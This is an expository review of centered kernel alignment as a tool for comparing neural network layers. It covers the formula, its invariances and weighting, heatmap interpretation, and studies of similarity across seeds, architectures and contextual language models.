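# What centered kernel alignment shows about matching layers across seeds, architectures and fine-tuning

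## What CKA measures and how layers are compared

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two neural network layers arrange the same set of inputs, on a scale from 0 (the patterns have nothing in common) to 1 (the patterns are the same). Researchers use it to compare networks that differ in their random starting point, design or training data, and to compare one network before and after further training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed this use in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), but the statistic is older. Its standard form is the same as the RV coefficient, which dates from the 1970s. The name comes from *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012), which is about choosing kernels (functions that measure the similarity of two inputs) for learning algorithms.

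Researchers base many of their beliefs about the inside of trained networks on CKA. For instance, they believe that early layers are similar across training runs while later layers differ more, and that fine-tuning a pretrained model mainly changes its top layers. How well CKA supports these claims depends on which differences between layers it detects and which it misses.

### Layers, representations and seeds

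A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation. Recording one layer's activations for ten thousand photographs produces a table with one row per photograph and one column per neuron. This table is the layer's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2025), a survey of the field, uses this definition. Convolutional networks produce a grid of activations for each image, which researchers can flatten into one long row.

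The seed is a number that sets a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, but often with nearly the same accuracy. Do they also end with the same representations?

Comparing neuron 17 in one run with neuron 17 in another doesn't show whether their layers match, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If you swap two neurons, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the network's output doesn't change. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives a proof. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so swapping before or after it gives the same result, and the next layer's reordered weights then cancel the swap. The same holds for the channels of a convolutional network. Training therefore doesn't tie a feature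 to a position. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons. Pairing each neuron with its best match only partly solves the problem, because a feature may depend on many neurons at once. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) lists this difficulty among the reasons for using CKA.

### From activations to a score

CKA can compare layers of different widths because it first compares inputs with one another inside each network, and only then compares the networks. For ten thousand photographs, each layer yields a 10,000-by-10,000 table of how similar its activations are for each pair of photographs. The table is the same size whatever the layer's width.

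Let X be the first representation and Y the second, with the same inputs in the same order. The calculation starts by centering both, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column. Without this step, a neuron with an activation near 100 for every input would add about 10,000 to the similarity of every pair of inputs, and any two networks containing such a neuron would look alike. Cortes and colleagues found that the uncentered measure was a poor guide to how well a kernel performed.

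The next step is to build a table of similarities between inputs. Each value in the table is the inner product of two inputs' rows, found by multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding up the products. The inner product is large and positive when the layer places both inputs in the same direction from the average, and negative when it places them in opposite directions. The full table, XXᵀ, is called a Gram matrix (the superscript T means that rows and columns change places). The second network's Gram matrix is YYᵀ.

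To compare the two matrices, multiply them entry by entry and add everything up. The sum is large when pairs that are alike in one network are alike in the other. A short identity gives the same sum in terms of neurons:

sum of the products of matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ = ‖YᵀX‖²

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how much one neuron of the second network varies together with one neuron of the first. The right-hand side adds up the squares of these entries over all such pairs, so the comparison doesn't require matching individual neurons.

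This sum still grows with the overall size of the activations. Dividing by the value that each network gives when compared with itself removes that dependence, and the result is linear CKA:

**CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)**

The score lies between 0 and 1 because the numerator is a sum of squares and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, cannot exceed the denominator. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices. Kornblith and colleagues also tried replacing the inner product with a distance-based measure of the similarity between two inputs. They got similar results in most experiments and made the linear form, which uses the inner product, their default. For large networks and datasets, researchers average the numerator and the two self-comparisons in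 the denominator over small batches of inputs before taking the ratio. Nguyen and colleagues introduced this method, using batches of 256.

### What the score ignores

Rotating all the rows of a representation together changes the activations but not the inner products between rows, so CKA stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying all activations by one constant also leaves CKA unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division, and centering removes a constant added to one neuron.

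A general linear map can stretch some directions more than others, which changes the CKA score. Researchers disagreed about whether such a map should affect a similarity measure. Stretching has little effect on earlier measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of neurons in each network that correlate as strongly as possible. A decent argument for disregarding stretching is that adjusting the next layer's weights could undo any invertible linear map, so the network would compute exactly what it did before.

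Kornblith and colleagues made two replies. The first is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for all full-rank representations, which means practically all representations. For example, after centering, three linearly independent neurons are enough to reproduce any pattern over four photographs, so CCA would give a perfect score to any two layers that each had three such neurons. The problem also arises in practice, because some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images. The second reply is that training depends on scale. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, makes progress first along the directions in which its input varies most, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. On this view,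 the amount of variation along a direction is a fact about the network, and a measure should preserve it. The drawback is that CKA is also affected by some changes that the next layer could have cancelled.

### Why large components dominate

How strongly size counts becomes visible when one rewrites the formula in terms of principal components, the directions of a representation ranked by how much of the variation between inputs lies along them. Each component has a pattern, with one value per input, and an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation it accounts for. Call the patterns of the first network u₁, u₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, and those of the second v₁, v₂, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂. Then

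**CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)**

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared overlap of two patterns. It is 1 if they coincide (up to sign) and 0 if they are unrelated. The mean squared canonical correlation, a common CCA measure, is the sum of these squared overlaps, without eigenvalue weights, divided by the number of neurons in the narrower layer.

Four imaginary photographs make the difference concrete. They vary in three respects, and each column below is a possible component.

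| Photograph | Dog or car | Day or night | Facing left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, day, left | +½ | +½ | +½ |
| Dog, night, right | +½ | −½ | −½ |
| Car, day, right | −½ | +½ | −½ |
| Car, night, left | −½ | −½ | +½ |

Suppose that a two-neuron layer in network A separates two dogs from two cars with eigenvalue 9 and day from night with eigenvalue 1. The layer in network B also separates dogs from cars with eigenvalue 9, but its component with eigenvalue 1 separates left from right. These three patterns do not overlap, so only the shared dog–car component contributes to the numerator, which is 9 × 9 = 81. Each square root in the denominator is √(81 + 1), and their product is 82. CKA is therefore 81/82, or about 0.99. It is so high because the two Gram matrices differ only in which dog–car pairs have an inner product of −2 and which have −2.5. The inner product of the two dogs is 2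 in both networks, as is that of the two cars.

Network C has a large component that separates left from right and a small one that separates day from night. A and C share only the small component, so the numerator is 1 × 1 and CKA is 1/82, about 0.01. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5 in both comparisons, since one of the two patterns agrees perfectly and the other not at all.

In the same example, stretching A's day-and-night neuron by tripling its activations raises its eigenvalue from 1 to 9. CKA between the old and new versions of A is then 90/√(82 × 162), or about 0.78. Both versions hold exactly the same information about the photographs, and CCA between them would be 1.

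Which answer is better depends on whether small components matter to the question. Later critics have objected that these components can carry information the task needs. Nguyen and colleagues point out the extreme case: when one component accounts for nearly all the variation in each layer, CKA reduces to the squared overlap between the two layers' dominant components.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive the same formula from linear decoding, which helps explain the weighting. Suppose we estimate a quantity, with one target value per input, from a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, and penalize large weights. For targets z, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, and the decoded signal is proportional to XXᵀz. The same procedure on Y gives a signal proportional to YYᵀz. Averaging the inner product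 of the two signals over random targets that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then normalizing, gives linear CKA. Low-variance directions add little to either signal because reading them would require large weights, which the penalty discourages. If the penalty applies to the size of the signal instead of the weights, the derivation gives the mean squared canonical correlation, and low-variance directions count in full.

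So a high score means that two layers would be similarly useful to such observers, on average over random targets. It does not mean that the networks compute their answers in the same way, and *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that these measures were not designed to establish a shared mechanism. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that adding a neuron to a layer and setting its outgoing weights to zero changes the Gram matrix but not the output. Using similar methods, they built small networks that compute exactly the same function yet have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices. They also found networks with different functions whose Gram matrices correlate highly. These networks have a single hidden layer, and the same-function pairs were constructed, so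 the results show what is possible, not what ordinary training tends to produce. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the solutions with the smallest weights all have the same geometry.

### Reading a heatmap

Comparing two fifty-layer networks gives 2,500 pairs of layers, and papers usually show the scores as a colored grid, or heatmap. One axis lists the first network's layers from input to output, and the other lists the second's. The axes are often longer than the network's stated depth because researchers also record the intermediate steps within each layer.

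When both axes belong to the same network, the diagonal is 1 by definition and the plot is symmetric about it. A checkerboard off the diagonal is typical of networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It appears because activations recorded just after such an addition resemble one another more than they resemble those recorded in between. A large bright square marks a long run of layers with nearly the same representation. Nguyen and colleagues named this pattern the block structure.

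When the two networks are different, the diagonal has no guaranteed value, so a bright diagonal is evidence that corresponding layers have similar representations. The grid below uses invented numbers to compare two three-layer networks trained from different seeds.

| | Seed B, layer 1 | Seed B, layer 2 | Seed B, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A, layer 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Seed A, layer 2 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
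| Seed A, layer 3 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

It can show three separate things. The first is layer matching, which is whether the highest score in each row falls on the expected layer, as it does here in all three rows. Kornblith and colleagues used this test to argue for CKA in 2019. The second is the height of the scores on the diagonal, which here are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60. The third is the depth trend, which is how those scores change from input to output, and here they fall.

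The answers can vary independently. If every number in the grid were halved, the matching would still be perfect, but no score would exceed 0.45. Raising the 0.52 in the bottom row to 0.63 would make layer 3 of seed A match the wrong layer, but it wouldn't change the height or the trend, which depend only on the diagonal.

Matching layers uses only the order of the scores within a row, so anything that inflates a whole row equally does not affect the match. The size of a score is much harder to interpret. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, looked for a threshold that would mark a good score. They started from random data, gradually adjusted it to resemble recordings from monkey brains according to a given measure, and noted the score at which the artificial data carried nearly as much information about the animals'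 task as the recordings did. On a single dataset, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures, and for any one measure it varied between datasets. A CKA of 0.8 therefore cannot be called high or low without a comparison. The baseline is not always 0 either. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that with few inputs and many neurons, even random matrices can score close to 1.

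Some studies compare two networks by reporting only the highest score across all layer pairs, which mixes up which layers match with how high their scores are. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that this maximum tends to rise with the number of layer pairs searched, even when the networks are unrelated, so deeper models look more alike just because they have more layers to compare.

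The trend in CKA with depth can be misleading, even though it seems safer to interpret than the absolute scores because the networks and inputs stay the same. Layers differ in width and in how much a few large components dominate them, and either difference can change the score. If CKA between matching layers falls from 0.90 in early layers to 0.60 in later ones, that is good evidence that the later layers diverge more between seeds only if a score of 0.90 would mean the same thing at both depths.

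## Matching layers across random seeds, 2017 to 2019

Before CKA, most evidence suggested that networks trained from different seeds had little in common in their middle layers. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The copies started from different random weights and reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of one another. For each neuron, the researchers looked for the neuron in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated with it most. Some neurons in the first layer had a nearly perfect match, while for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. On average, the matches were best in the first and fifth convolutional layers and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core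 of features and that each also learns rarer ones that the others lack.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared whole layers to catch features that depend on several neurons at once. Its measure keeps the principal components that account for 99% of each layer's variation, applies CCA to them and averages the resulting correlations. The researchers trained a convolutional network twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and again found that the first and last layers were alike between the two runs and the middle ones were different.

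Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, used a stricter criterion. They looked for a group of neurons in each of two corresponding layers such that weighted sums of either group reproduce every neuron in the other, within a chosen error. The score is the share of all neurons in the two layers that belong to the largest such groups, and it was almost zero in most convolutional layers of deep networks. Layers near the input scored higher, as did some near the output, but Wang and colleagues gave little weight to either result, because early layers process the same images through small filters that leave little room for difference, and two accurate networks have to agree on their outputs. They left open whether the networks had learned different representations or the method was a poor way to measure similarity.

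### A test with a known answer

Kornblith and colleagues blamed the measures. Showing that a measure is at fault requires a case with a known answer, so they proposed matching layers between networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds.

The researchers trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. For every layer except the output layer, they tried to find the corresponding layer in each of the other nine networks. Guessing would succeed about one time in ten. They then repeated the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had twelve sublayers, alternating between attention sublayers, which pass information between words, and feed-forward sublayers, which process each word separately. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly, with a range for the encoders because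 the researchers recorded activations at four points within each sublayer.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
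| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Distance-based CKA | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) introduced PWCCA, a weighted average of the CCA correlations in which directions that account for more of a layer's activations count for more. Linear regression measures the share of one layer's variation that weighted sums of the other layer's neurons can predict. Distance-based CKA has a setting for how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The table gives results for the middle of three settings; the other two gave 80.6% and 99.3% on the convolutional networks.

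On the convolutional networks, CKA found the right layer almost every time, while the CCA measures did about as well as guessing or worse. Kornblith and colleagues also tried SVCCA with cut-offs other than 99% of the variation, but none revealed the order of the layers. The numerator of CKA alone, without the division by the two self-comparisons, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time, so the normalization matters a great deal.

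Width probably explains much of CCA's failure. The first layers of these networks produce 16,384 activations per image (16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid), and the last convolutional layers produce 2,304. The comparison used the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Weighted sums of 16,384 random neurons can reproduce about a third of the variation in any pattern over that many images, even pure noise. A wide layer therefore gets a high CCA similarity with any other layer and can outscore the correct but narrower match. CKA is less affected because it gives little weight to the many low-variance directions that make such accidental fits possible.

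The transformer results fit this explanation. All layers of the encoders have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), so no layer had an advantage because of its size. Every measure did far better than guessing, and linear CKA was no longer the best. For activations recorded after the residual connection, it matched 73.6% of sublayers, against 95.2% for the mean squared CCA correlation, and it beat that measure at only one of the four recording points. The large gap between CKA and CCA is therefore specific to convolutional networks whose layers differ greatly in width, and isn't a general ranking of the two methods.

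CKA did detect one pattern in the encoders that CCA can't. CKA heatmaps show a checkerboard at the point where the network rescales each channel separately, with attention sublayers resembling each other and feed-forward sublayers resembling each other. CCA can't detect this pattern because its scores are the same before and after the rescaling.

### Is it a fair test?

The test rests on the assumption that corresponding layers are the most similar, but training doesn't guarantee this. One run might finish detecting simple textures in its second layer and another in its third. A measure that paired those two layers would fail the test even though it had matched them correctly.

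For the convolutional networks, the result removes most of this worry. No measure could pick the expected layer 99.3% of the time unless the networks' layers corresponded by position. CCA's poor results on the same networks therefore mean that it missed a correspondence that exists. If every measure had failed, it would have been unclear whether the measures or the assumption was wrong.

It is less clear what the correspondence consists of. Layers in the same position may share learned features, but they certainly share their number of channels, their resolution and the size of the image patch that feeds each neuron, all of which the architecture fixes before training. These shared properties could account for some of the 99.3% accuracy, and the published accuracies, which cover only trained networks, don't show how much. Matching layers between different architectures has the same weakness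 but is still informative. When Kornblith and colleagues compared a plain 10-layer network with a 14-layer residual one, only CKA gave an orderly correspondence. When networks differed in depth, the deeper network's additional layers seemed to fit between the existing ones.

The test is also lenient, because the right layer only has to score higher than the wrong ones. A measure can therefore pass while missing differences in small components, like those between networks A and B in the earlier example with dogs and cars. The test also requires layers that are distinct enough to tell apart. Some of the paper's very deep networks don't meet this condition, because more than half of their layers closely resemble the last.

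Kornblith and colleagues credit CKA with capturing the intuition that networks trained from different seeds "should be similar to each other". That is a stronger requirement than matching layers correctly. If researchers prefer a measure because it finds such networks similar, they can't then cite its high scores as evidence that the networks are similar. This circularity affects the height of the scores but not the matching result, because the formula contains no information about where a layer sits in the network.

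### Where the depth trend comes from

Linear CKA reliably matched both early and late layers in the matching test, so the claim that early layers agree and later ones diverge does not come from this test. Ten networks give 90 ordered pairs, and with nine layers each that makes 810 matches, of which linear CKA got about six wrong. Even if all six errors were in a single layer, that layer would still be matched correctly about 93% of the time.

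In the 2019 paper, the trend comes from two other experiments. In one, Kornblith and colleagues varied the number of channels per layer and compared ten networks at each width. CKA between seeds rose with width and approached 1, and the early layers levelled off at smaller widths than the later ones. At moderate widths, early layers therefore agree more closely across seeds than later layers do. But the gap shrinks as the networks widen, so it reflects the networks' limited size rather than depth itself. Networks also tended to be more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network.

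The other experiment compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has similar small images in 100 classes. The early layers had similar representations and the later layers did not, whichever dataset the test images came from. This is good evidence that early layers don't depend much on the task. It provides little evidence about seeds, because the two groups of networks were trained to distinguish different classes, and that alone would probably make their later layers differ.

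Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a step that standardizes activations during training. The networks' representations were similar overall and differed most at the last convolutional layer.

The trend was also observed before CKA. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. As measured by PWCCA, the early layers of all ten networks were equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more alike than those trained on shuffled labels, though still far from identical. At the output layer, the networks within each group gave almost identical outputs on the training images. Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks are more alike, and that groups of networks with more similar representations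 had higher test accuracy (the correlation between accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96).

PWCCA does no better than guessing at finding the matching layer in a convolutional network, but it shows the same trend with depth and the same effect of width as CKA. Because the two measures are rather different, their agreement supports the trend better than either result alone.

The earlier studies had described a different pattern, in which networks were similar near the input and output but differed in the middle. Much of the disagreement comes from which layers each study compared. Networks that classify accurately have to become similar again at the output, so a comparison that includes the last layers will show a recovery that one ending at the last convolutional layer will not. Wang and colleagues had already attributed the similarity near the input to the shared images and small filters,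 an objection that later critics of CKA developed.

Raghu and colleagues also reported that lower layers reach their final form earlier in training than upper ones, which sounds similar to the depth trend. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. By the paper's own similarity index, only the first two layers settled before the end of training. Both results compare a network with itself later in training. They are not evidence about agreement between seeds, because a layer could settle early in every run but reach a different representation each time.

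### What training contributes

Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA was much lower between trained and untrained networks than between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the shared early representations require training.

The comparison shows that training changes the representation. Testing whether training makes networks more alike requires comparing untrained networks with each other. In language models, measured similarity can be lower after training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between pairs of untrained models and 0.612 between the trained versions, over 14 models and 800 problems. A nearest-neighbor measure of whether the same inputs lie close together in both models also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

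*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same reversal of CKA in the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. But the overlap of nearest neighbors was three to six times higher after training, and the paper attributes the reversal to a few activation dimensions with very large values. So the two studies disagree on whether training made the models less alike or CKA only made it look that way. Both compare models of different designs rather than seeds of one design. Across seeds, *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports an average neighbor overlap of 0.83 between untrained copies of the same vision architecture, and close to zero between trained and untrained models. A low score between trained and untrained networks, like the one Kornblith and colleagues found, therefore does not rule out that untrained networks closely resemble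 one another.

Kornblith and colleagues examined what trained networks have in common by breaking down the formula for CKA. Multiplying the pattern of one of network A's principal components by A's Gram matrix scales it by the component's eigenvalue and leaves its direction unchanged. Multiplying the same pattern by network B's Gram matrix has the same effect if B contains that component with the same strength, but the result is shorter or points in a different direction if B lacks the component.

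For two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the two matrices had similar effects on A's largest components and different effects on the rest. In the 64-neuron penultimate layer, the shared part had about 10 dimensions. This is roughly what one would expect, since all that remains at that depth is to separate the ten classes. A high CKA score there therefore reflects agreement in fewer than a sixth of the available directions.

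In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for the images of each class, in a wider 10-layer network, and averaged the results. The scores were similar to those for all images together, so the networks represent differences between images of the same class in similar ways, as well as differences between classes. Two networks might, for instance, both place the same few cat images unusually close to the dog images.

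### Seed studies in 2025 and 2026

The depth trend also appears in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *TextTeacher* (2026) compares three small vision transformers trained from different seeds and finds that their early layers are similar, while their deeper layers vary substantially. Adding a training objective guided by text made the deeper layers more alike.

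*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Its models each learned a single task, such as one involving distances, with three seeds per task. CKA rose from layer 3 to layers 4–6. Most of these scores compare models trained on different tasks, so they are closer to the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiment than to a comparison of seeds alone, and they contradict that experiment's result. Even models trained on the same task sometimes varied considerably between seeds. At layer 5, scores between single-task models were as low as 0.48. When models learned two tasks each, every score between different task combinations at that layer exceeded 0.84. Models trained on the same tasks with different seeds also agreed more as the number of tasks grew.

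These results resemble what Morcos and colleagues found with shuffled labels. In all three cases, later layers became more alike when the training signal left fewer ways to succeed, through true labels, text guidance or additional tasks. If that is the cause, later layers diverge because the task allows different solutions, and how much they diverge should vary with the training setup.

CKA studies of seeds give less consistent results for language models. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained tiny transformers on an artificial language resembling Python code, using 30 seeds, which gave 435 pairs of models. In two-layer models, average CKA between seeds was about 0.25 for the outputs of the attention sublayers and 0.54 for those of the feed-forward sublayers. In four-layer models, the figures were 0.25 and 0.47. These are averages over all layers, so they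 don't show whether similarity changes with depth. The scores are low, but the models pass on at most 20 numbers per token, and Kornblith and colleagues had found that narrow networks agree least. Because the two kinds of sublayer scored so differently, a study could report seeds as rather similar or rather different depending on which sublayer's activations it recorded. Training first on part of the grammar raised the attention score in two-layer models to as much as 0.30 and slightly lowered the feed-forward score.

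*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a much higher figure for language models trained from three seeds. It used CKA to compare each model's layers with one another, and the resulting heatmaps correlated above 0.99 across seeds. The same pairs of layers are therefore similar in every run, but the runs may still arrange their inputs differently, because two models can change their representations by the same amounts from layer to layer while starting from different ones.

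*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses seeds more carefully. It covers 25 models of the GPT-2 small design, with five seeds for each of five training corpora. It uses CKA between seeds to measure reproducibility and CKA between corpora to measure how distinct the corpora's effects are. Scores between seeds of the same corpus are the baseline, and a score between two corpora points to distinct effects only if it is lower.

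Other methods support parts of these findings for language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) matches at least 99% of features between nine seeds of a small Pythia model at intermediate layers, but only 62% at the last layer. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the output probabilities of larger models grow closer again across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Models with similar representations can still give different answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. They found that the representations remain similar across seeds, but that the same models' agreement on multiple-choice questions was only about halfway between chance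 and perfect.

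## Comparing contextual language models, 2020

By 2019, several groups had released pretrained language models that differed in architecture, training objective and training text. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues compared ten of them in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), using CKA and several other measures. This study is the main source of the claim that language models of different designs are similar in their lower layers.

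All ten models produce contextual word representations. Older systems stored one fixed vector for each word, so "bank" had the same vector in sentences about rivers and loans. A contextual model computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's representations, on average. Because a word's vector changes with its context, each row of a representation stands for one occurrence of a word when researchers apply CKA to these models.

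### The models and the data

| Family | Models compared | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Recurrent with 2 or 4 layers; transformer with 6 layers | One network predicts the next word, another the previous word |
| GPT and GPT-2 | Transformers: GPT, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | Predict the next word from the words before it |
| BERT | Transformers with 12 or 24 layers | Predict hidden words from the words on both sides |
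| XLNet | Transformers with 12 or 24 layers | Predict words in a random order, each from those earlier in that order |

A recurrent network, unlike a transformer, reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Transformer-ELMo, the 6-layer ELMo variant, is the most useful model in the set because it combines ELMo's training objective with the transformer layers used in the other families.

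Wu and colleagues ran the models on the development set of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences. When a model split a word into pieces, they used the representation of the last piece. They got very similar results on sentences from the web. They published the comparisons as heatmaps without printed scores, so readers can tell which pairs of layers score higher much more easily than they can tell how high the scores are.

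### Similar layers, different neurons

The study's neuron-level measure matches neurons much as Li and colleagues did for image classifiers. It counts negative correlations as well as positive ones and averages each neuron's best correlation over the layer. The resulting heatmap is bright in blocks along the diagonal and dark elsewhere, which means that neurons have close counterparts in other layers of their own model but few in other models. The CKA heatmap, by contrast, also has fairly high scores between models. Wu and colleagues concluded that different architectures can have similar representations made up of different neurons.

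They also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other layer, which gave the highest similarities between models. A neuron with no single counterpart in another model may therefore correspond to a combination of that model's neurons.

The sizes of these scores are not comparable across measures. If two layers had one neuron each and the neurons' correlation was 0.5, the neuron-level and regression measures would both give 0.5, but CKA would give 0.25, the square of the correlation. The finding is based on the different patterns in the heatmaps.

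Residual connections probably contribute to the neuron-level pattern. In a transformer, they carry each neuron's value to the same position in the next layer, so neighboring layers have matching neurons almost by construction, while two separately trained models have no such connection between them.

Models with the same architecture can also have different neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens to compare GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlations in the other models were, on average, more than 0.5 above a baseline computed from randomly rotated neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in a GPT-2 medium model passed, and about 4% in a GPT-2 small model. These percentages don't carry over directly to the work of Wu and colleagues, who compared the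 outputs of whole layers, because these neurons are inside the feed-forward sublayers. Still, if two runs of GPT-2 also have few matching neurons, we can learn little about the designs of BERT and GPT-2 from the lack of matches between them. The fairly high CKA between designs is more informative.

Wu and colleagues subtracted each layer's average SVCCA similarity from its average neuron-level similarity. The difference mostly grew with depth, so they inferred that higher layers concentrate information in fewer neurons. But a drop in SVCCA similarity alone would also increase the difference, and their heatmaps show lower SVCCA similarity between models in the higher layers.

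### Depth and training objective

Lower layers are more similar across models than higher layers are. In the heatmaps, this appears as bright horizontal stripes, where a lower layer of one model scores high against a wide range of layers in another. The stripes are clearest with CKA but also appear with SVCCA and PWCCA. Because each stripe covers so many layers, it is not evidence that specific layers match.

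The evidence for layer matching is better within families. The heatmap comparing the 12-layer BERT with the 24-layer one has a bright diagonal, so the middle layers of one resemble the middle layers of the other. Kornblith and colleagues had found a similar correspondence between image classifiers of different depths.

Lower layers of XLNet resemble higher layers of BERT. Wu and colleagues suspected that XLNet's training objective caused this shift. A test that requires layers to match by relative depth would count it as an error, but other evidence suggests that it is real. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on each layer of the 12-layer versions to perform five linguistic tasks, such as recognizing names and identifying grammatical relations. They measured how much each layer's representations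 shortened a description of the correct answers. By this measure, XLNet concentrated linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT did. Wu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they compared attention weights, which record how much each word draws on every other word.

Models of the same family were the most similar overall. Transformer-ELMo uses the same building blocks as BERT but has ELMo's training objective, which helps separate the effects of architecture and objective. Its layers were more similar to those of the other ELMo models and GPT than to those of BERT or XLNet. Wu and colleagues concluded that the training objective considerably affects similarity.

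### Could the training text explain it?

Families also differ in their training text, which Wu and colleagues acknowledged they couldn't control for. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) report in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* that all three ELMo variants trained on the same 800 million tokens of news. GPT trained on 800 million tokens from unpublished books, and BERT on that book collection plus the English Wikipedia.

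Shared training text could therefore explain why Transformer-ELMo resembles the other ELMo models, but not why it is closer to GPT than to BERT. Neither GPT nor BERT was trained on the news collection, and BERT's training text includes GPT's.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had already shown that the objective matters when the text is the same. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, they trained transformers with the same design and initial weights on the same sentences to predict the next word, predict hidden words or translate. They compared the models with PWCCA, which had matched layers well in transformers of constant width. The objective made much more difference than the seed, and the next-word model differed more from the other two than they did from each other.

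However, neither study fully separates the training objective from the architecture. A model that predicts the next word must not have access to that word, so its attention covers only earlier words. Each of ELMo's networks is similarly restricted to one direction, whereas BERT's attention covers both. Voita and colleagues suggested the available context as one reason for their result. The similarity between Transformer-ELMo and GPT may come as much from the one-way flow of information, which is in place before any training, as from what the models learn by predicting words.

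### What untrained models share

Wu and colleagues also computed CKA for GPT-2 and XLNet models with random weights. Even without training, models from the same family were more similar than models from different families. Some of the resemblance within families therefore comes from their design, which makes the family result considerably weaker evidence about learning. The control didn't include ELMo, GPT or BERT, so it doesn't show how much of Transformer-ELMo's position is due to design.

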